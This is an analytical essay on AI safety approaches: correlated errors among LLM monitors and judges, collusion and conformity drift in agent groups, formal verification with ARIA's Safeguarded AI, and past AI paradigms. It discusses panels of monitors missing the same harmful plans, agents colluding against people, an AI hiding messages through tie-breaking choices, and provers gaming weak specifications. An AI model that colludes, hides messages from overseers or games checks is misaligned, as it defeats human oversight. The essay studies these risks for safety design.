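The idea that many minds are better than one has an exact form, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and the voters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. Take 11 members who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

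$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} \, 0.7^k \, 0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.922$

or about 92%. Now suppose that half the time all 11 share one judgement, perhaps because they learned from the same misleading text. In those cases the group is no better than one member, so its overall accuracy is

$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.922 \approx 0.811$

or about 81%. Adding members can't make up the loss. Even a million of them would be right at most $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1 = 85\%$ of the time.

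For safety, the more important figure is how often every monitor misses the same danger. If 11 independent monitors each have a 30% chance of overlooking a harmful plan, all of them overlook it about once in 560,000 cases. If they instead rely on a single shared judgement half the time, they all overlook it in 15% of cases.

Designers could let any single monitor block a plan, instead of taking a majority vote. If the monitors were independent, this would catch nearly every harmful plan, but it would also block many more harmless ones. If each monitor wrongly objects to 5% of harmless plans, 11 independent monitors will block 43% of them. Monitors that all make the same judgements would cause fewer false alarms, but they would still miss the same 15% of harmful plans.

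Several studies have now measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. To find out how many independent votes the panel was worth, he used the formula

$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example above, the correlation is 0.5, so the 11 members are worth 1.8 independent votes. Kohli's judges had a correlation of 0.39 on his main dataset, so the nine were worth about 2.2. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6.

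The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The "right" answer on these items was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on a separate test with definite right answers, the nine models were worth only 2.0 independent votes.

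Using models from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to share more of their errors than weaker ones, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

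Agents built on one underlying model probably share even more mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average for different models was 0.24. Kaplan's plan to customise existing models could have this problem, because millions of personal agents might be built on a handful of models. Giving the agents different information and tools could make their errors more independent, but different instructions alone may not, since rewording the instructions to Kohli's judges made almost no difference.

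Kaplan's white paper also says that the network will "always remain more powerful and intelligent than any of its components". Simple voting can't guarantee that. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always pick it, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A group does much better when something outside it can recognise a correct answer, as Lean can with mathematical proofs, because then only one member needs to be right.

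Discussion, unlike voting, lets agents explain their reasons and correct one another, but they may still miss mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed group discussions. The groups failed less because of isolated early mistakes than because they didn't check or repair them. Agents often converged on an answer that none of them had verified. Because the study covered only failed discussions, it doesn't show how often discussion succeeds, but it does show that agreement among agents is weak evidence that anyone has checked the answer.

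### Collusion, drift and the rules

Members might also cooperate against the people who rely on them, which would be worse than making the same honest mistakes. Drexler has the most careful answer to this risk, because he doesn't assume that any member is trustworthy. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar members who interact repeatedly, can see one another's actions, and know all this about each other. Designers can reverse these conditions by using many systems with different training and conflicting aims, giving each one only the information it needs, and wiping its memory between tasks. If any one critic can expose a deceptive answer, a conspiracy has to include every critic to succeed.

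This argument gives designers something definite to build and test, but current practice is moving away from several of its conditions. Companies run many copies of the same few models, and Kaplan wants his whole network to learn as it works. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in agents being copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes, but this similarity would also make it easier for them to collude. Tomašev and colleagues also cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by reacting to the market, without communicating, so an auditor who read every message between such algorithms would find no agreement.

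Groups can also drift without colluding. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and chose again. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the formula

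$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}$

Here $m$ runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to 1, when everyone supports the first. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures how much they favour the first opinion regardless of the majority.

Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided will tend to adopt it. But if 48 of the 50 agents already support the second opinion, the chance falls to about 4%, and the group can keep the second opinion for a very long time even though every agent prefers the first. If $h$ were 0.3, the preference would be strong enough that the group would always return to the first opinion. De Marzo and colleagues report that about 60% of the opinion pairs they tested on Google's Gemini, and 30% on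 ChatGPT, fell in the range where a group can get stuck.

They also added agents that never changed their position, then later removed them. On one topic, 35 such agents permanently changed the position of a group of 50, while on another even 225 had no lasting effect. This is a real danger, but 35 infiltrators among 50 members is a large attack. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also notes that this research counts an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position. A group that abandons its members' default view on a political question hasn't necessarily done anything harmful.

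Shear accepts that drift is a permanent risk. *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* quotes him as saying that under organic alignment, every agent has to keep realigning itself and can make a mistake at any step. He compares the failures of this approach to cancer and those of centrally controlled systems to coups. He could fairly object that De Marzo and colleagues connected models that had never learned to live in a group, whereas Softmax wants to train agents together so that getting smarter helps them stay aligned. But such agents might learn to be loyal to one another rather than to people, much as the cells of a healthy body cooperate with each other while its immune system kills outsiders.

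Somebody also has to write the rules. Kaplan would let participants vote, but a vote can't settle who counts as a participant, which questions come up, or what happens when a majority wants to harm a minority. If one owner can register a thousand agents, the owner may get a thousand votes, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues want to tie every agent to a legal identity. They would also hide the details of monitoring from the agents so that the agents can't learn to evade it. This secrecy would be hard to combine with the fully open system Kaplan describes.

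Averaging values also differs from averaging guesses. When many people guess a number, their errors partly cancel out, so the average gets closer to the truth. But if half of a population wants to ban something and the other half wants to allow it, there may be no right answer for the average to approach. A vote can still be a fair way to decide, and Kaplan has good reason to object to a few people at an AI company deciding for eight billion. That objection is about legitimacy, though, and a legitimate decision can still be dangerous.

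### What the track records measure

Kaplan's main evidence is PredictWallStreet, a company that combined the forecasts of ordinary investors. In the podcast, he says that after 14 years of work it powered a hedge fund that traded billions of dollars and ranked in the top 10 in 2018. His white paper's source for the ranking is his own video. Even if the figures are right, one good year could be luck. Still, making money in a competitive market is harder than doing well on a test of one's own design.

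The result came from people, whose mistakes may be more independent than those of language models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of questions, about twice as many as his nine models. So success with a human crowd doesn't show that a crowd of AI agents would do as well. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study of seven systems for making AI agents work together, where the gains over a single agent were often minimal. Shen's teams did beat single agents at business tasks, but they were less ethical.

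Most importantly, the fund's record measures performance, not safety. Its returns would have been the same even if a hostile member could easily have taken over the network, as long as nobody tried. Kaplan says his design can run on existing language models, so he could test its safety fairly cheaply. He could tell a few agents in a small network to pursue a forbidden goal, tell a single agent of similar ability to do the same under the same conditions, and compare how often each succeeds.

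Rosenberg's evidence is also about accuracy. In one test, 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar that held 659. Individuals were wrong by 55% on average. Averaging their guesses cut the error to 25%, and a discussion through his system cut it to 12%. A very old version of ChatGPT was off by 42%. Rosenberg also reports that one of his groups predicted the first four horses in the 2016 Kentucky Derby in the right order, at odds of 540 to 1. He admits that luck played a part, and a single win at long odds means little without knowing how many other predictions failed.

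He has a good reply on safety, though. His system can't do much without its human members, so it can't easily escape their control, and they can object to a bad plan before anyone acts on it. But relying on people makes the system slower, so it is hard for it to compete with AI agents. It also shares some of AI's problems. The same language model may carry messages between all the groups, and if it leaves out a certain kind of objection, that objection will never spread. The gumball test measured whether the crowd reached a good answer, but testing safety would require checking whether a biased or hacked language model could steer the crowd to a bad one.

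Drexler offers arguments rather than results. He also forecasts that general-purpose agents would have no compelling advantage over services, but companies in 2026 sell such agents. His approach doesn't depend on that forecast and can still guide anyone willing to divide work into limited tasks. But he says that services could help bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

Google DeepMind now treats the behaviour of groups of AI agents as an unsolved research problem. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven reports that Rohin Shah, who directs the company's alignment research, sees a new class of risk in agents that take instructions from other agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from the company and its partners for outside research, including work on realistic test environments and ways to monitor large populations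 of agents. It says new abilities and behaviours can emerge suddenly when agents interact, and that "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor these transitions".

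## Formal verification first: what a proof does and does not cover

A mathematical proof is better evidence than agreement among AI agents, because a program can check every step. Some researchers therefore want to base AI safety on proofs. A proof can give more certainty than any number of tests, but it covers only a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings. It can't ensure people's safety unless that description matches reality.

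### How a proof covers cases that nobody tested

Suppose a programmer writes a function that takes two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns the larger one. If each number has 64 bits, there are $2^{128}$ possible pairs, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Formal verification covers them all by reasoning about the code. The function returns $a$ if $a \ge b$, and $b$ otherwise. Either way, the result is at least as large as both numbers, so the function meets this requirement for every pair.

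The requirement, or specification, was that the result must be at least as large as $a$ and at least as large as $b$. This is too weak, because a function that always returns the largest number the computer can store would also satisfy it. The programmer has to add that the result must equal $a$ or $b$. A proof can't reveal this kind of omission, since it shows only that the code meets the specification as written.

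Proofs about real programs can run to many thousands of lines, but the program that checks them may need only a few hundred. An unreliable AI can therefore do the hard work of finding the proof, as it can in mathematics when Lean checks the result.

### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this method from programs to AI systems that act in the world. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Many people outside AI research make similar claims, but this is one of the most careful versions.

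Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also reveals little about a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but with a deeper theory of engineering the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

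"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a guarantee with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can establish that its outputs are acceptable.

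The world model, the specification and the verification can each be weak or strong. A world model might be another opaque neural network, a set of cause-and-effect rules that experts have audited, or, most ambitiously, a description proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. A specification might cover one narrow danger or, in theory, everything people want. Verification ranges from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to read. A developer could honestly advertise a flawless proof that relies on a poor world model, so readers can't learn much from the label "formally verified" until they know about all three parts.

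### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose, for example, that the specification for a water tank is that the level must never rise above 100 cm. A controller reads a sensor once a minute. If the reading is 90 cm or less, it opens the inlet for the next minute. Otherwise it keeps the inlet closed.

The world model assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 2 cm, that an open inlet raises the level by at most 4 cm a minute, and that the level can't rise while the inlet is closed. If $h$ is the true level, $r$ the reading and $h'$ the level at any time in the next minute, then

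$|r - h| \le 2, \qquad h' \le h + 4 \text{ (open)}, \qquad h' \le h \text{ (closed)}$

Suppose the level starts at 96 cm or less. If the reading is 90 or less, the true level is at most 92, so it can reach at most 96 in the next minute. If the reading is above 90, the inlet stays closed and the level can't rise. Either way, the level is still 96 or less a minute later. The same argument applies to every minute after that, so the tank never overflows.

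The model leaves open how much water people draw from the tank, so the proof holds for any amount. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way. A model would allow a range of behaviour instead of predicting what people will do, and the proof would have to hold for all of it.

But any of the other assumptions could turn out to be wrong.

| Assumption | What happens instead | Result |
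|---|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate to 2 cm | Its float jams at 85 cm | The inlet stays open, and the tank can overflow in under 4 minutes |
| The inlet adds at most 4 cm a minute | An engineer fits a pump that adds 10 cm | The level can reach 102 cm |
| Water enters only through the inlet | Rain adds 0.5 cm a minute | A level of 96 cm passes 100 cm after 8 minutes |
| The inlet closes on command | It sticks open | A level of 96 cm reaches 100 cm in a minute |

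The proof is still valid in all four cases, because its conclusion follows from its assumptions. The pump is perhaps the most worrying case, since the engineer may never have heard of the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for an unreliable model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a system with a proof for $n$ steps will be safe with a probability of at least

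$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$

If the chance of failure is one in 10,000 each minute, the tank stays safe for an hour with a probability of at least 99.4%, but for a whole day that bound falls to 87%. This is one reason to let a system run only for a short time before requiring a new check. The formula doesn't supply $\varepsilon$, so somebody has to estimate it from experience with sensors, pumps and weather.

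A monitor can also check for signs that the model is wrong. Under the assumptions, the sensor can never read more than 98, so a higher reading could trigger an emergency drain. That would help with the rain but not with the jammed float. The engineers would need a second sensor to detect the jam, because a constant reading of 85 fits the model if people are drawing water as fast as it comes in.

The specification has a gap too. A controller that never opens the inlet satisfies it but leaves the town without water. The engineers could add a requirement that the level stay above 20 cm, but they couldn't prove it without an assumption about how fast people use water, which they had avoided until then.

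Now suppose the town puts a large neural network in charge of the tank to save electricity. The engineers keep the old rule, so the network can open the inlet only when the reading is 90 or less. The same proof still works, because it doesn't depend on why the inlet is opened. A great attraction of this approach is that nobody has to understand the network. But the guarantee covers only the inlet. If the network can also send email, its emails might persuade a technician to recalibrate the sensor. The proof doesn't rule this out, because its world model doesn't include email or technicians.

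### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, objects that proofs are about symbols, and that no machine in the physical world comes with a proof of how it will behave. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that flaws in the landing software wouldn't cause a failure. The proof didn't cover the descent or what would happen if a transistor broke. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

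Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson thinks this would require simulating the human body. The best cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a person has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the idea would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

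Omohundro replies that he never proposed that. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. More generally, he argues that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Chip designers already do this by following rules that keep their chips predictable, so they don't have to simulate every atom.

This reply works for the machine, but the board still has to know which sequences are dangerous, and a researcher who needs a new sequence has to wait for the board's decision. Hatfield-Dodds says of the whole approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Moving the problem can be worthwhile, because experts can take their time inspecting a list and an AI can't use persuasion to get around it. But the public's safety still depends on the list being accurate.

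Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, defends models that are deliberately too cautious. To rule out new viruses, a model could reject any virus with a protein that might let it into a human cell, without having to predict the course of an illness. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The tank example has the same drawback on a smaller scale, because the controller stops filling the tank at around 90 cm even though it holds 100.

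Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated plan to harm people, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while the guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try. They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world and that theirs at least writes them down. Readers can then look for mistakes in the assumptions. For example, someone who reads "water enters only through the inlet" may notice that it ignores rain.

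Harm is even harder to define formally than physics. Dickson asks how anyone would specify that a chatbot must not misinform people, when a genuine photograph can mislead them in the wrong context. Ammann agrees that conversation is too open-ended, and recommends the approach for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains rather than chatbots, because the science there is good and engineers can say which conditions to avoid. They may not have to define safety completely. They can let an advanced controller take any action as long as a simple backup controller could still return the system to a safe state, and prove only that the backup could do so.

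Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood problems when asked whether the method is feasible, and about general AI when asked why it matters. This seems to me the most damaging criticism, since the systems people fear most are general agents that deal with human beings. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. That's a good reason to fund the work, but it reduces the proposal's claim from providing a safe replacement for dangerous AI to protecting against dangerous AI that other people build.

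An AI that is allowed to answer only formal questions could still hide messages in correct answers. Suppose it has to find the cheapest delivery schedule and 1,024 schedules tie. By choosing among them, it can send 10 bits of information to an accomplice. Ammann proposes adding tie-breaking rules until exactly one answer is right, and requiring a proof that it is the only one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

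Few jobs have a unique answer, however. Dalrymple estimates that tasks that do could eventually make up 5 to 12% of the economy, according to the notes to *Alignment with Awakening*, his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. That would be an enormous market, but companies would want other AI for the rest. Hatfield-Dodds says a system that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent, since a user can write a loop that keeps asking it what a robot should do next. Omohundro agrees, and sees this as a reason to put gatekeepers on the infrastructure that such agents would try to use.

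### The record of verified software

Ordinary software is the best place to see how well proofs work, because developers have used them there for decades. Two well-known successes are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). By the mid-2010s, researchers had found thousands of bugs in other compilers with test programs, but they had found no case in which the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code.

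Both projects took a lot of work. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years. That is about 340 lines per person per year. CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

The American defence research agency DARPA put verified software through a harder test in its HACMS programme. Teams hardened the control systems of real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and professional attackers then tried to break in. The verified components held up. ARIA relies on this result a good deal, but it isn't a neutral judge, because its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to run HACMS. Still, few of the other proposals for safer AI have been tested by people trying to make them fail.

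*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows that proofs can miss bugs. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or a machine crashes. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems, all with machine-checked proofs, and found 16.

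| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A duplicated message could make the system carry out a request twice |
| The protocols with proofs | 0 | |

The absence of bugs in the protocols is impressive, because these protocols are notoriously difficult and Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature systems without proofs have many bugs in them. The proofs did what they were supposed to do. Almost all the problems came from a few hundred lines of surrounding code and text, where the developers had made assumptions about the outside world. For example, one system relied on a network that never lost or duplicated messages, but its servers communicated by a method that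 does both.

Fonseca and colleagues found only 16 bugs in the three systems, all research prototypes, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other software. They also built tests aimed at the assumptions, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers of a verified system therefore still need to test it, but they can concentrate on a much smaller area.

An attacker can also concentrate on what a proof doesn't cover. ARIA reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An AI that can do this can also search for weaknesses that a proof leaves out. Some attacks don't involve faulty code at all. ARIA estimates that 60 to 70% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from those that rely on deceiving people or tampering with suppliers, so even perfect proofs about all the world's software would leave most of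 that cost in place.

### Neural networks in 2026

Proving things about a neural network directly is much harder than proving them about a gatekeeper. The usual method takes a range of inputs and works out the range of possible outputs. For example, if a neuron computes $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and $1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$. The method then passes this range on to the next layer. If every possible output of the final layer is acceptable, the network is safe for all the infinitely many inputs in the original range.

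The ranges tend to get too wide as the calculation moves through the network. Suppose two neurons always give the same output, somewhere between 0.5 and 1.1, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the ranges will give a range of −0.6 to 0.6. Better tools track such relationships or split the inputs into smaller regions, but the computation this takes increases quickly as networks grow.

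Formal verification works for small networks with a clear job. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, an example that engineers can run in a 2026 release of commercial software, verifies properties of networks that produce steering advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. Typically, the network must never output that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can state this requirement exactly because the inputs are quantities such as distance and angle. This avoids a problem with neurosymbolic cars, whose networks may have learned the wrong meaning of "pedestrian".

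Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition, and Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) announced the seventh for July in Lisbon. In a separate 2026 contest, four tools attempted 12 problems in which a neural network controls a physical system, much like the tank. These are serious engineering problems, but the systems involved are far simpler than a general assistant.

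The two sides mostly agree about large language models. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for useful verification, and that tools often treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact, which can make their conclusions irrelevant to the real network. Omohundro also doesn't expect direct verification to be practical for such models, which is why he hopes to use gatekeepers instead. Another obstacle is that nobody knows how to write "never manipulates the user" as a statement about a model's parameters, though it's easy to prove that the model's probabilities lie between 0 and 1. An outsider who claims to have verified a general AI has probably proved something about a component, so the first thing to ask for is the exact statement they proved.

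### ARIA changes course

The biggest practical trial of these ideas was ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which had £59 million in funding and Dalrymple as director. It set out in 2024 to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in areas like power grids under mathematical guarantees. The demonstrations were supposed to help build agreement that such AI should act only through gatekeepers. One strand would give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning.

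ARIA stopped that strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that general models would soon have many of the abilities the funding was meant to produce, and that he would probably have selected no team.

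ARIA next made a more fundamental change by cancelling the planned second phase of its work on physical applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI, so they would achieve much less if anyone could download a powerful model and use it without a gatekeeper.

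Ammann took over as director, and Ammann's new thesis from May, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It says timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A further £20 million call will pay three to six teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles. The teams build for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for one week, and the funded teams review what happened in the last week. After the first round of applications closed on 1 July, ARIA kept the call open on a rolling basis and wrote on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would announce the successful teams "in the coming months".

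This case is evidence about timing and adoption. The programme needed several years to develop its methods and then needed competitors to accept a restriction, but the models it was meant to restrain improved too quickly for either. The case doesn't show that gatekeepers don't work, because ARIA cancelled the larger physical trials before they could produce evidence either way. ARIA deserves credit for stopping work that had lost its purpose.

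The programme also depended on those models from the start, because it planned to have AI write the mathematical models and proofs that people were too slow to write. This dependence does little harm to the proofs, since the checker works the same way whether or not the prover can be trusted. It even helps, because every improvement in general models makes verification cheaper without ARIA paying for it. But a team that trains its own specialised prover is competing with companies that spend billions, and its work may be obsolete before it's finished. Any project that uses the current approach's models to replace that approach is likely to face the same problem.

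Dalrymple has gone further than the programme. In the 2026 interview, he says the original idea was to treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", useful inside a containment vessel. He no longer expects the world to cooperate on containing it, and expects large numbers of well-aligned AIs, trained in more or less the current way, to use proofs to establish trust among themselves and defend against the bad ones. The Cognitive Revolution quotes him as saying that his evidence for this is so personal that he "can't even transfer" it. His change of mind therefore gives other people little reason to change theirs, though it is striking that a leading advocate of making AI safe without having to trust it now relies on AIs being trustworthy.

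### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models had to write programs to meet 12,504 specifications and prove that the programs were correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a lot since, and they now prove famous conjectures in mathematics.

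But the benchmark supplied the specifications. Suppose that in a typical project, proofs take 80% of the effort and specifications and assumptions take 20%. If AI cuts the effort for proofs by a factor of 100 and changes nothing else, the project takes $0.8 + 20 = 20.8\%$ of the original effort, and 96% of that goes into specifications and assumptions. Even if proofs took no effort, the project would still take a fifth of the original effort. Ammann makes the same point about trust, which she says "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs scale up.

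Powerful provers may also make bad specifications more dangerous. A human programmer asked to return the larger of two numbers knows what is meant, even if the specification doesn't say that the result must be one of the two. An AI rewarded when the checker accepts its proof might return the largest number the computer can store. ARIA argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof must cover every case. That is true of errors in the code, but a proof offers no protection when the program satisfies a wrong specification.

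Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help here by looking for situations where two versions of a specification give different results, so that people can decide which one they meant. For the tank, it might ask whether the inlet should ever open. This is probably the most useful thing it could do, because people are better at judging an example than at foreseeing it. But no checker can confirm that the AI has raised all the questions that matter. If it left one out, perhaps because the omission served its goals, the checker would still accept the proof. Ammann's thesis accepts that how much AI can help people depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists among its open questions whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

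ARIA doesn't rely on proofs alone even in cybersecurity, where specifications are relatively easy to write. It warns in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete and that a proof's assumptions may fail in use, so it pays for the attacking team. That team will be able to watch the verified software being built and will report every successful break-in. If ARIA publishes those reports and sorts the break-ins as Fonseca and colleagues sorted their bugs, readers will be able to see how much of the danger lies outside the proofs now that AI can search for it.

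## What became of earlier promises of a new paradigm

General models improved too quickly for ARIA's original plan, and faster-moving rivals have overtaken many other attempts to rebuild AI on new principles. The record of those attempts can provide an initial estimate of a new proposal's chance of success, before anyone examines its details. That estimate depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar. A person who thinks of Japan's Fifth Generation project will expect the next proposal to fail, while one who thinks of neural networks will suspect that experts are wrongly dismissing it, as they did neural networks.

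### Four promises that fell short

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford began writing down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum, the best-known advocate of these expert systems, expected them to spread through the professions. In a 1979 test of one such system, MYCIN, outside specialists rated treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had written each one. They judged 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best of the Stanford doctors. Even so, hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

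The computer maker Digital had more success with XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each customer's order and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. But XCON grew to more than 10,000 rules, and engineers had to keep rewriting them as the products changed. By about 1990, the market for expert systems as a general technology had collapsed, though they were still worth the money in narrow areas where somebody could afford to maintain them.

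Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan to build computers that reasoned by logic on specially designed hardware. Early plans included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The project spent about $400 million and built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but it didn't deliver the translation system. By the time the project wound down in 1992, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that industry had little use for the special ones.

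Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give machines common sense by writing it down, one statement at a time. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it didn't. When Lenat died in 2023, the project had used around 2,000 person-years and had tens of millions of statements, and people were still adding more.

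The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union made the idea the centre of its Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest in 2014, and Markram soon lost control of the project. In 2015 his group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat. A human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many. By 2019, when Markram's ten years ran out, it was clear that the original promise had failed. The project ended in 2023 and cost about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases and new computing tools, but no simulated brain.

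Lenat and Markram at least gave dates and quantities, so others could tell that they had missed their targets. Expert systems are harder to judge because MYCIN passed its test and XCON made money, but the claim that such results would spread to everything else failed.

### A rejected idea that won

In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, presented the perceptron, an early neural network. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total is above a threshold. *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

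Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that a single layer of such units has severe limits. The easiest example is exclusive-or, which gives 1 only when its two bits differ. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $t$, one unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$

The second and third conditions imply that $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ isn't negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so $w_1 + w_2 > t$. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work.

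A second layer solves the problem. One unit fires when at least one bit is 1, another fires when both are 1, and a third fires when the first does and the second doesn't. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do this, but nobody had a good way to train them. They judged that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and presented this as an intuition for others to confirm or reject. The intuition turned out to be wrong, though their proof was correct.

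For *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. He reports that several groups were moving away from neural networks before the book *Perceptrons* came out. Researchers already knew about the limits of single layers and had tried without success to train deeper networks, and symbolic AI was attracting most of the money. Olazaran argues that people came to treat the book as a proof against neural networks in general, which it never was, and that the story that it unjustly killed the field became popular after neural networks revived in the 1980s.

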